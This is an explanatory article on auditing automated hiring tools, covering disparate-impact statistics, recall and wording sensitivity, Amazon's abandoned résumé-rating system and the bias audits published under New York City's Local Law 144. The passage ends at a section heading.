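# Audits of automated hiring tools: unequal rejection rates, sensitivity to wording and missed qualified applicants

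## Hiring tools, and what audits of them measure

Automated hiring tools are programs that filter, score, rank or recommend job applicants. Most of them run in or alongside an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to receive, store and filter applications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that more than 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. New York City regulates some of these tools as automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which it defines as software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a human decision on hiring or promotion.

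Researchers often use "audit" loosely to mean any systematic check of what a hiring tool does to applicants. An audit may check whether the tool rejects some groups more often than others, whether its output changes when an applicant rewords a résumé without changing the qualifications, or how many qualified people it turns away. US discrimination law provides terms and a rule of thumb for comparing groups, and the audits that New York City requires make only that comparison. Most of the evidence on wording and missed applicants comes from researchers' experiments.

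### Where software can reject an applicant unseen

An application usually begins with a form, which may include questions that can disqualify an applicant, such as whether they hold a required licence. A parser then extracts job titles, dates and skills from the résumé and stores them as separate fields. A tool filters or scores the applications, sometimes after applicants have taken a test or recorded an interview. Recruiters review the remaining applicants, interview some and hire a few.

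Software can reject applicants at any point before recruiters read their applications, most simply by applying a cut-off score. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor whose software sorted applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend". Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. When there are fewer applications, a low ranking is less likely to mean rejection. In earlier work that the researchers cite, employers short-listed between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking.

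A ranking can in effect reject applicants without a cut-off. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that some employers interview down the list until they make an offer, so they never consider the applicants below that point. Searches in an applicant tracking system work similarly, since a recruiter sees only the applications that match the query. In both cases, an auditor has to decide what counts as "selected" before calculating selection rates.

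### Kinds of tool

A keyword filter checks résumés for terms a recruiter has chosen. A search for a hospital post might require "registered nurse" and "pediatric". Simple filters match strings of letters, so a nurse who meets both requirements but writes "RN, children's ward" matches neither term. Some products add lists of synonyms or count matches to rank applicants, but someone still has to anticipate each variant.

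Models trained on past hires replace the recruiter's list with statistical weights. A developer collects examples of people whom the employer has hired or rates highly, picks a comparison group, and fits a model that separates the two. The model's scores depend heavily on which examples the developer chooses. For each client, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and compared them with random profiles from its own database. A high score from such a model means that the applicant resembles current employees. Nobody had shown that the people in the comparison group would do the job badly.

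Embedding tools use a neural network trained on large amounts of text to turn each document into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar content get similar vectors. The tool compares the job advertisement's vector *a* with the résumé's vector *b* by computing the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). Values near 1 indicate a close match. The method is attractive because "RN" and "registered nurse" should get similar vectors without a synonym list. But tone, length and layout can also change the vector, and a recruiter cannot easily tell which part of a résumé raised or lowered the score.

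Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can process the advertisement and the résumé together. The vendor or employer writes a prompt, an instruction to return a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates, often with reasons. The model can infer supervisory experience from eight years of running a hospital ward, which a keyword search would miss. Its answer may also depend on the wording of the prompt or the résumé.

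Scored games and video interviews rely on material other than résumés. Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 online games, which the company used to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. Video interview products score recorded answers. As of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from HireVue, which sells such products. Rewording a résumé cannot change a game score, so a test of résumé wording doesn't apply to the games, although it may apply to a filter that the same employer runs earlier.

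### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In law, a practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages one protected group more than another. US federal guidelines call this adverse impact. To measure it, an auditor computes each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and divides that by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact, so this tool just passes.

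The ratio takes no account of how many people stand behind it. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, the other only ten. Had the small firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men. Analysts therefore add a test of statistical significance, which asks how easily a gap of that size could arise by chance. Bommasani and colleagues use a common one, the two-sample z-test:

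z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups pooled. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant. If the tool selected both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The small firm's z is about 0.5 and the large firm's is about 1.6, so neither gap is significant. At the large firm's hiring rates, the gap would become significant only with around 145 applicants of each sex. An impact ratio from a small applicant pool is therefore weak evidence, whether the ratio is low or high.

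In very large pools, by contrast, almost any difference is significant, which is a reason to require both a low ratio and a significant z, as Bommasani and colleagues do. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written when the rule was new, shows by calculation that in many situations the rule produces large errors of both kinds, flagging fair procedures and passing unfair ones.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's comparisons, a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. One that accepts 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points and affects far more people. Since most tools produce a continuous score, whoever sets the cut-off partly determines the ratio. An employer could choose a cut-off that both groups pass at equal rates even though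 one group is overrepresented at the top of the ranking. A recruiter who works from the top down would then favor that group.

### The rule's standing in US law

The background to the four-fifths rule is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such practices even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991, but the four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination.

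The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). Smaller differences may count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical. The agencies also undertook to look first at the "bottom line", and would not ordinarily examine each component of a hiring process that showed no adverse impact overall. A screening tool with a poor ratio could therefore go unexamined if later stages offset it.

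Courts have given the four-fifths rule even less weight. The Supreme Court called it only a rule of thumb in 1988, and Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a court may find disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and may decline to find it when the ratio is lower. Statistics are only the start of a case, which then has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and meets a "business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

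Under the guidelines, employers show that a screening tool is job-related with evidence of its validity, meaning how well it ranks better-qualified applicants above less-qualified ones. The most direct evidence is a correlation between scores and later job performance. Employers may instead show that a test samples the work, or that it measures a characteristic important to the job. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to selection tools that use artificial intelligence.

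Federal enforcement policy reversed in April 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directed all agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact rules and called for the administration to review pending investigations and lawsuits. The EEOC then moved to close its own disparate-impact investigations, Mondaq reported in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

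The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. They also objected to the burden of proving validity, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements depending on the type of study. On their reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. In a response summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), a group of former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the statute's bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as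 compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the law requires screening devices to measure what the job requires and that résumé-scoring programs should be held to the same standard.

The opinion does not bind the courts, but agencies have acted on it. In July 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, issued an interim rule that removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept a job-relatedness requirement. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned a final rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies would continue to use the guidelines. By October the White House was reviewing the plan, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate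 Impact Guidance*. Lawyers at Constangy, in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), advise employers to keep monitoring their selection rates because liability under the statute will outlast the guidelines. Rescission may still weaken one of the few legal pressures on employers to study whether their tools pick the right people.

### Recall, precision and changes of wording

Recall and precision measure how well a tool picks qualified applicants. Recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool advances, and precision is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. A qualified applicant whom the tool rejects is a false negative, and the false negative rate is one minus recall. An employer with one vacancy and a thousand applicants may care only about precision, since it needs only a handful of good candidates, but recall is what matters to the applicants.

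Lexical sensitivity is change in a tool's output when a résumé's wording changes but the qualifications stay the same. A simple example is a nurse who loses an interview because she wrote "RN" instead of "registered nurse". Recall collapse is a steep fall in recall after a modest change in wording or in the cut-off score. If 40 of 50 qualified applicants score 70 or above, but 30 of those score between 70 and 72, raising the cut-off from 70 to 73 reduces recall from 80% to 20%.

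An impact ratio compares selection rates between groups. It doesn't show what share of the applicants a tool advances are qualified (precision), or what share of the qualified applicants it advances (recall). Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and 50 in each group are qualified. The tool advances 20 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants from each group. Both selection rates are 25%, so the impact ratio is 1.0 and an audit of selection rates would find no disparity. Precision is 80%, but recall is only 40%, because the tool rejected 60 of the 100 qualified applicants.

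In the second case, the tool advances every qualified applicant and nobody else, so its recall and precision are both 100%. But 50 of the 100 people in one group are qualified, and only 35 of the 100 in the other. The impact ratio is therefore 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 and the z-test gives about 2.1, so the tool fails both parts of the usual standard. The employer would have to defend it in court, but would have an unusually strong defence. The dispute would then mainly be about how the employer defined "qualified", because an unnecessary requirement could have produced the gap.

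The arithmetic behind both cases is short. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, r the tool's recall for that group, and f the share of unqualified applicants whom it wrongly advances, then

selection rate = q × r + (1 − q) × f

An audit of selection rates measures only the left-hand side, and many combinations on the right give the same total. If the tool in the first case had advanced 10 qualified and 15 unqualified people from one group, that group's selection rate would still be 25% and the impact ratio still 1.0, but its recall would have dropped to 20%, half that of the other group. Raghavan and Kim describe such tests as "insensitive to accuracy". They also warn about developers who remove data and rebuild a model until it passes, since the resulting model may not treat anyone more fairly.

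### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Employers rarely know their tool's recall, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. In the first case above, the employer meets the 50 people the tool advanced. From interviews, and later from job performance, the employer might learn that 40 of them were qualified and so calculate the tool's precision. The other 60 qualified applicants are among the 150 the tool rejected, and the employer has no interview notes or performance reviews to identify them.

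The gap also affects validity studies. An employer can correlate scores with job performance only for the people it hired, and if it hired by score, they all scored high. A narrow range of scores tends to weaken the correlation, which is why the 1978 guidelines call for documentation of any statistical adjustment for "restriction of score range". Developers have an advantage over outside auditors because, as Raghavan and Kim note, training data include outcomes. A developer can therefore compare a model's errors across groups before anyone uses it. But those outcomes depend on earlier selection. With data like pymetrics's, recall would mean the share of current employees whom the model correctly identifies, and it would leave out capable people whom the employer had never hired.

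An employer could estimate how many qualified applicants its tool misses by interviewing a random sample of those it rejects. Among 30 people drawn from the 150 rejections above, about 12 should prove qualified, enough for a rough estimate that the tool is missing 60. The employer would have to conduct extra interviews and be willing to question a product it has paid for. Researchers without access to an employer's applicants use easier methods. They have experts label résumés as qualified or unqualified before a tool scores them, or they write résumés to a known standard. Both methods measure recall against a judgment of the résumé rather than job performance.

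## Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Amazon built, tried out and abandoned the best-known example of a biased hiring tool. Most public information about it comes from Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters article based on interviews with five unnamed people who knew the project. Amazon began work in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. One source described the goal as an engine that would take 100 résumés and pick the five people to hire. The team also wanted software to crawl the web for promising candidates, so some of the people it rated may never have applied.

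The team built 500 models, each for one job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical roles were not gender-neutral. The models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. One source said the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat "women's" and the college names neutrally, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways.

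The tool was also bad at finding qualified people, which many retellings leave out. The sources told Dastin that, because of problems with the underlying data, it often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs. The technology was returning results "almost at random" when Amazon shut the project down, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) adds that the tool never returned strong candidates.

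A random ranking has no validity. If 20 of 100 applicants are qualified and a tool picks five at random, on average one of the five will be qualified, which gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 5%. In a large pool, the tool would also select men and women at about the same rate and so pass an audit of impact ratios. Amazon's tool therefore cannot have been both entirely random and biased against women. The sources may have been describing different models, or the scores may have been mostly noise with a consistent penalty for certain words.

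### Whether recruiters used the tool

Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute this. Both accounts could be true if recruiters saw the recommendations only during trials. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Amazon Pulled the Plug on an AI Recruitment Tool That Was Biased* described the system as a trial that never operated independently, and said the company cancelled it because the candidates were not strong enough. An Amazon source told The Verge that the company had several reasons for cancelling it and had eventually fixed the gender bias. Amazon published no test to confirm the fix.

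Many retellings nevertheless describe a working system that turned women away. Women's Media Center's *Amazon’s now-defunct AI hiring tool was anti-woman* describes a tool that Amazon "was using to evaluate potential hires", and People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* describes one that was "rejecting women candidates". Some writers may have missed Amazon's denial, which came after the first reports and does not appear in the version of the Reuters story that ran as The Guardian's *Amazon ditched AI recruiting tool that favored men for technical jobs* (2018). But even that version describes the tool as experimental and says recruiters never relied solely on its rankings. Nobody has shown that the tool rejected any applicant, though recruiters may have overlooked some women because of its ratings.

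Amazon never published the training data, the selection rates for men and women, the impact ratios or any estimate of recall. Reuters did not report how many stars a candidate lost for the word "women's". No member of the team appears to have since given a public account under their own name. The case is good evidence that a model can learn to penalise words associated with women, but it does not show how much this would have reduced women's chances.

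Amazon kept working on automated screening. In 2018 it still used a "much-watered down version" of the engine for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity. On an undated page about its hiring tools, Amazon says that for some types of role, machine learning now moves some applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their résumés, while recruiters review the rest. The company says it checks that its tools benefit all demographic groups similarly, but it gives no selection rates. Elsewhere Amazon reports that when it uses its matching technology in initial screening, candidates who reach the interview stage are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round. That suggests better precision, but it doesn't show how many qualified applicants the technology missed.

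### How a model learns to penalise a word

Reuters attributed the bias to the predominance of men among past applicants. An invented example shows how this can happen. A developer collects 100 résumés from successful applicants for a programming job, 90 of them men and 10 women. For comparison, the developer takes 100 résumés from other programmers, half of them women. The model then gives each word a weight:

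weight = log₂(share of successful résumés with the word / share of comparison résumés with the word)

A word that is equally common in both groups has a weight of 0, and one that is half as common among the successful résumés has a weight of −1. An applicant's score is the sum of the weights of the words on their résumé. Suppose that the men and women are equally good programmers but use some words at different rates:

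| Word | Men using it | Women using it | Successful résumés | Comparison résumés | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| executed | 40% | 20% | 38% | 30% | +0.34 |
| volunteered | 10% | 30% | 12% | 20% | −0.74 |
| women's | 0% | 20% | 2% | 10% | −2.32 |

The model was given no information about gender. "Women's" has a large negative weight simply because the successful group includes few women. "Java" has no weight because it is equally common in both groups, even though the job may be impossible without it. Dastin's sources described the same pattern at Amazon, where the models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as knowing particular programming languages. This may be one reason the tool recommended unqualified people. In the example, someone who cannot program but "executed" a marketing plan scores higher than a programmer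 whose résumé contains only "Java".

Small samples may have made the scores less reliable. A word that happens to appear on two successful résumés and one comparison résumé gets a weight of +1, nearly three times that of "executed". With 50,000 terms, many words could get such weights by chance, and splitting the data among 500 models would leave fewer résumés for each. That could make scores close to random, although the sources did not say what was wrong with Amazon's data.

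A mostly male applicant pool does not always produce a biased model. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply, the company hires 10% of each, and the developer compares the successful applicants with the rejected ones. If 20% of the women in each group use "women's", the word appears on 2% of both successful and rejected résumés, and its weight is zero. The model would learn a penalty only if the company had been less likely to hire applicants who used the word.

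Explanations differ on why Amazon's tool discriminated against women. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (2018) that software looking for résumés like those of a mostly male workforce will reproduce that workforce. Parasurama and Sedoc write in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) that the model learned from past hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Either could be right, because Reuters did not report what Amazon's models counted as success or what they compared it with.

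### Why deleting words leaves the bias in place

In the invented example, setting the weight of "women's" to zero reduces the average gap between men's and women's scores from 0.68 to 0.22. A gap remains because women still lose more points for "volunteered" and gain fewer for "executed". These words are proxies for gender because men and women use them at different rates, even though the words don't refer to gender. A developer could delete them too, but a model with 50,000 terms is likely to contain many more proxies.

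Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much information about gender remains after such deletions. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms, and each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often do different jobs, so the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés. They then trained classifiers to predict gender and measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier, given a random man's résumé and a random woman's, rates the woman's as more likely to be from a woman. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

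A simple word-frequency model scored 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links reduced this to 0.78. Removing 29 gendered words, such as "womens", "sorority" and "waitress", reduced it only to 0.75, and removing hobbies as well made almost no difference. A more sophisticated neural network, BigBird, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text.

Deleting the 29 words is close to what Amazon did with "women's". The list omitted "his", "mom" and "actress", which were among the words most informative to BigBird, as was "wellesley", the name of a women's college. Less obvious clues included "volunteered" and "organized" for women and "founded" and "competed" for men. Neither "executed" nor "captured" was among the 20 verbs most predictive of men, so a list of suspect words from one company may be of little use at another.

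The researchers next removed words from the résumés, starting with the most informative. BigBird's score fell to 0.72 after 10,000 deletions and to 0.54 after 40,000. However, they did not retrain it on the shortened résumés, and a retrained model might have found clues in the remaining words.

They also trained a screening model to predict which applicants had received callbacks. Deletions did not hurt its performance until the gender score had fallen to about 0.7, but by the time gender was almost undetectable, the screening model was useless. Some of the lost performance may not matter to an employer, since a model that predicts callbacks also reproduces any bias in recruiters' past choices.

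### Gendered wording and real differences in work

Some words reveal gender because men and women in the same occupation specialise in different work. In *The Resume Paradox*, Minot, Maier and colleagues (2023) compared men's and women's résumés within occupations, drawn from a collection of more than 200 million US résumés, after inferring each worker's gender. Among software developers, "requirements", "cases" and "tests" were more common on women's résumés, and "embedded" and "hardware" on men's. The researchers think this is because a greater share of women work in quality assurance and a greater share of men work close to the hardware. An employer hiring someone to program embedded systems has a good reason to look for "embedded". Ignoring the word would make the tool less valid, but counting it could produce a disparate impact that the employer would have to justify.

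Minot and colleagues also used embeddings to compare workers' descriptions of their jobs with standard lists of each occupation's activities. Men's descriptions matched the correct occupation better than women's in computing and mathematical occupations, while women's matched better in office and administrative jobs. A tool that compares résumés with job advertisements could therefore favour one gender even if it was not trained on data about past hires.

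Applicants who use AI to write their résumés may end up with gendered wording they didn't choose. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-matching profiles, combining each profile with 40 different names. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Classifiers could still often tell whether the original name was male or female, with an AUROC of 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a gendered equivalent, such as "Fachmann", and Gemini tended to use "Profi". The researchers suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt.

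Hobbies can strongly indicate gender when they fit stereotypes, even though removing them from the IT résumés made little difference. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. Language models identified the intended gender with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). But the researchers had chosen stereotyped details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so real résumés would probably be harder to classify.

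A model that can infer gender from a résumé may not use it in its ratings. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gendered wording affects language models' estimates of what an applicant should earn. The researchers started with 300 résumés and varied the self-description separately from the name, title and pronouns, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Descriptions coded as male used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and those coded as female used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". The researchers tested four models in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Some of the effect may have nothing to do with gender, since a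 technical lead and a people manager may do different work for different pay.

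## The bias audits published under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring and promotion software. Since July 2023, some employers in the city have had to publish their tools' selection rates every year, so outsiders can examine figures for products from more than 20 vendors.

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces it. DCWP (2023) proposed one set of rules in September 2022 and another that December, and held a public hearing on each. It adopted the final rules in April 2023 and began enforcement on July 5.

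### Who has to publish an audit

According to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, to fully remote jobs attached to such an office, and to employment agencies there. It covers both screening and final decisions, but only for employees seeking promotion and people who have applied for a specific position. An employer doesn't need an audit to use software that searches the web for people to invite, as Amazon's team hoped to do.

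A tool counts as an AEDT only if it uses machine learning or similar statistical methods. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this excludes software whose weights are set by hand, even if someone chose them to discriminate. A simple keyword filter would therefore probably not be covered by the law.

The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. It does so under DCWP's rules if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on a test and 30% on an interview needs an audit, but an employer that gives all three equal weight doesn't. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that two employers can therefore use the same model and have different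 obligations. Applicants cannot tell how much weight an employer gives a score.

This wording was the main point of dispute while DCWP drafted its rules. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments from the last round. Vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because it would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the test remained.

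An employer covered by the law may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it in the past year. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the city does not license or approve auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

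Under Local Law 144, no audit result counts as a failure. The law allows an employer to publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help an applicant suing under federal, state or city discrimination law.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and the median

If the tool sorts applicants into those who advance and those who do not, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it produces a score, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group scoring above the median of everyone in the data. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. A complete audit covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, although auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

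An employer with many applicants is unlikely to advance half of them, so the ratio at its own cut-off may be quite different. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. Group A averages 51 and group B averages 49, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The overall median is 50. The impact ratio then depends on how many applicants advance:

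| Share of all applicants who advance | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

The required audit would show a ratio of 0.85, above four-fifths. An employer that advanced only the top tenth would have an actual ratio of 0.70. The scores are the same in every row. The ratio falls because group A's bell curve is close to group B's in the middle but proportionally much higher far out in the upper tail.

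The median can also hide a disparity completely. Suppose both groups average 50, but the standard deviation is 10 for group A's scores and 8 for group B's. Half of each group scores above 50, so the audit's ratio is 1.0. The cut-off for the top tenth is about 61.5. In group A, 12.5% score above it, compared with 7.5% in group B, a ratio of 0.60.

DCWP first chose the average as the dividing line and later switched to the median. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the change caused delays and extra work. A fixed dividing line makes it easier to combine data from employers with different cut-offs. But Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers choose their own thresholds, and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

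The required audit does not test whether a tool is sensitive to wording or misses qualified applicants. DCWP describes the required rates and ratios as a minimum, so an auditor may do more. The law also does not require comparisons by age or disability, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required categories.

### What the published audits report

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them vendors, and 11 auditors had conducted the audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies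 had posted a report.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. When each audit's breakdowns by sex, by race and by both are counted as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's rate. In the rest, both the group with the low rate and the group compared with it varied, with no clear pattern.

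The audits found no low ratios by sex alone. Differences between most of these tools and Amazon's may help explain this, as may the fact that many audits measured only whether applicants scored above the median. Those audits also pooled jobs, so a tool that favoured men for engineering posts and women for administrative ones could have a ratio near 1.0 overall.

In an earlier and smaller collection of 13 distinct reports from 2023, Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues' 53% is much higher partly because it is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and each audit contains many ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in a complete audit had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one low ratio. This calculation is only illustrative, because the groups overlap and real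 ratios are therefore not independent.

Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in small groups, and DCWP does not require statistical significance. The law makes the problem worse by comparing every group with the one that has the highest rate. When there are many groups, the highest rate is likely to be partly due to luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that choosing the comparison group after seeing the data makes the test invalid. In conventional disparate impact analyses, the analyst chooses the protected group in advance.

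Some auditors did not follow the city's definition of the impact ratio. The definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. In one audit, the auditor seems to have excluded groups below 2% of the data when choosing the denominator but still reported their ratios. Excluding a small group in this way can change whether a result looks acceptable. If a small group has a selection rate of 60% and two large groups have rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio for the group at 42% is 0.70 when the small group is included and 0.84 when it is excluded.

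Readers can also misread a correct ratio. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, published audits of software that flags applicants for suspected plagiarism. In these audits, a high "selection rate" is bad for a group, so Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their calculations.

### Pooled, duplicated and invented data

Auditors are supposed to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and 75% of the reports did. Another 16% used test data, which DCWP allows when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The researchers could not tell what the remaining 9% used.

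DCWP's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. In at least one audit, a standard Python function generated the scores at random. With random scores, about the same share of every large group will be above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1.0 whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group, which is also no evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

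Historical data can also mislead because an auditor may combine records from several employers, and from unrelated jobs, as long as they all used the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed any of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose one employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and advances half of each. A smaller employer has 100 of each and advances 40 men and 20 women, so the ratio of women's rate of advancement to men's is 0.50. Together they advance 540 of 1,100 men and 520 of 1,100 women, for a ratio of 0.96, and both employers could post that figure. Bommasani and colleagues could calculate ratios for each position at pymetrics, but the published audits rarely contain enough detail to do so. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of them.

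Pooling may explain why different employers posted identical numbers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published reports on HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group did the audits for all four. Gerchick and colleagues call such repetitions "silent duplicates" because the reports included no notice that the figures also appeared elsewhere. Applicants to JetBlue could not tell how many of the people in its audit had applied there.

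Tools are hard to follow over time. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Employers often overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it.

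Vendors and auditors have nevertheless drawn confident conclusions. One dashboard marked every result green although the audit relied entirely on test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had given a failing result.

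### Applicants of unknown race or sex

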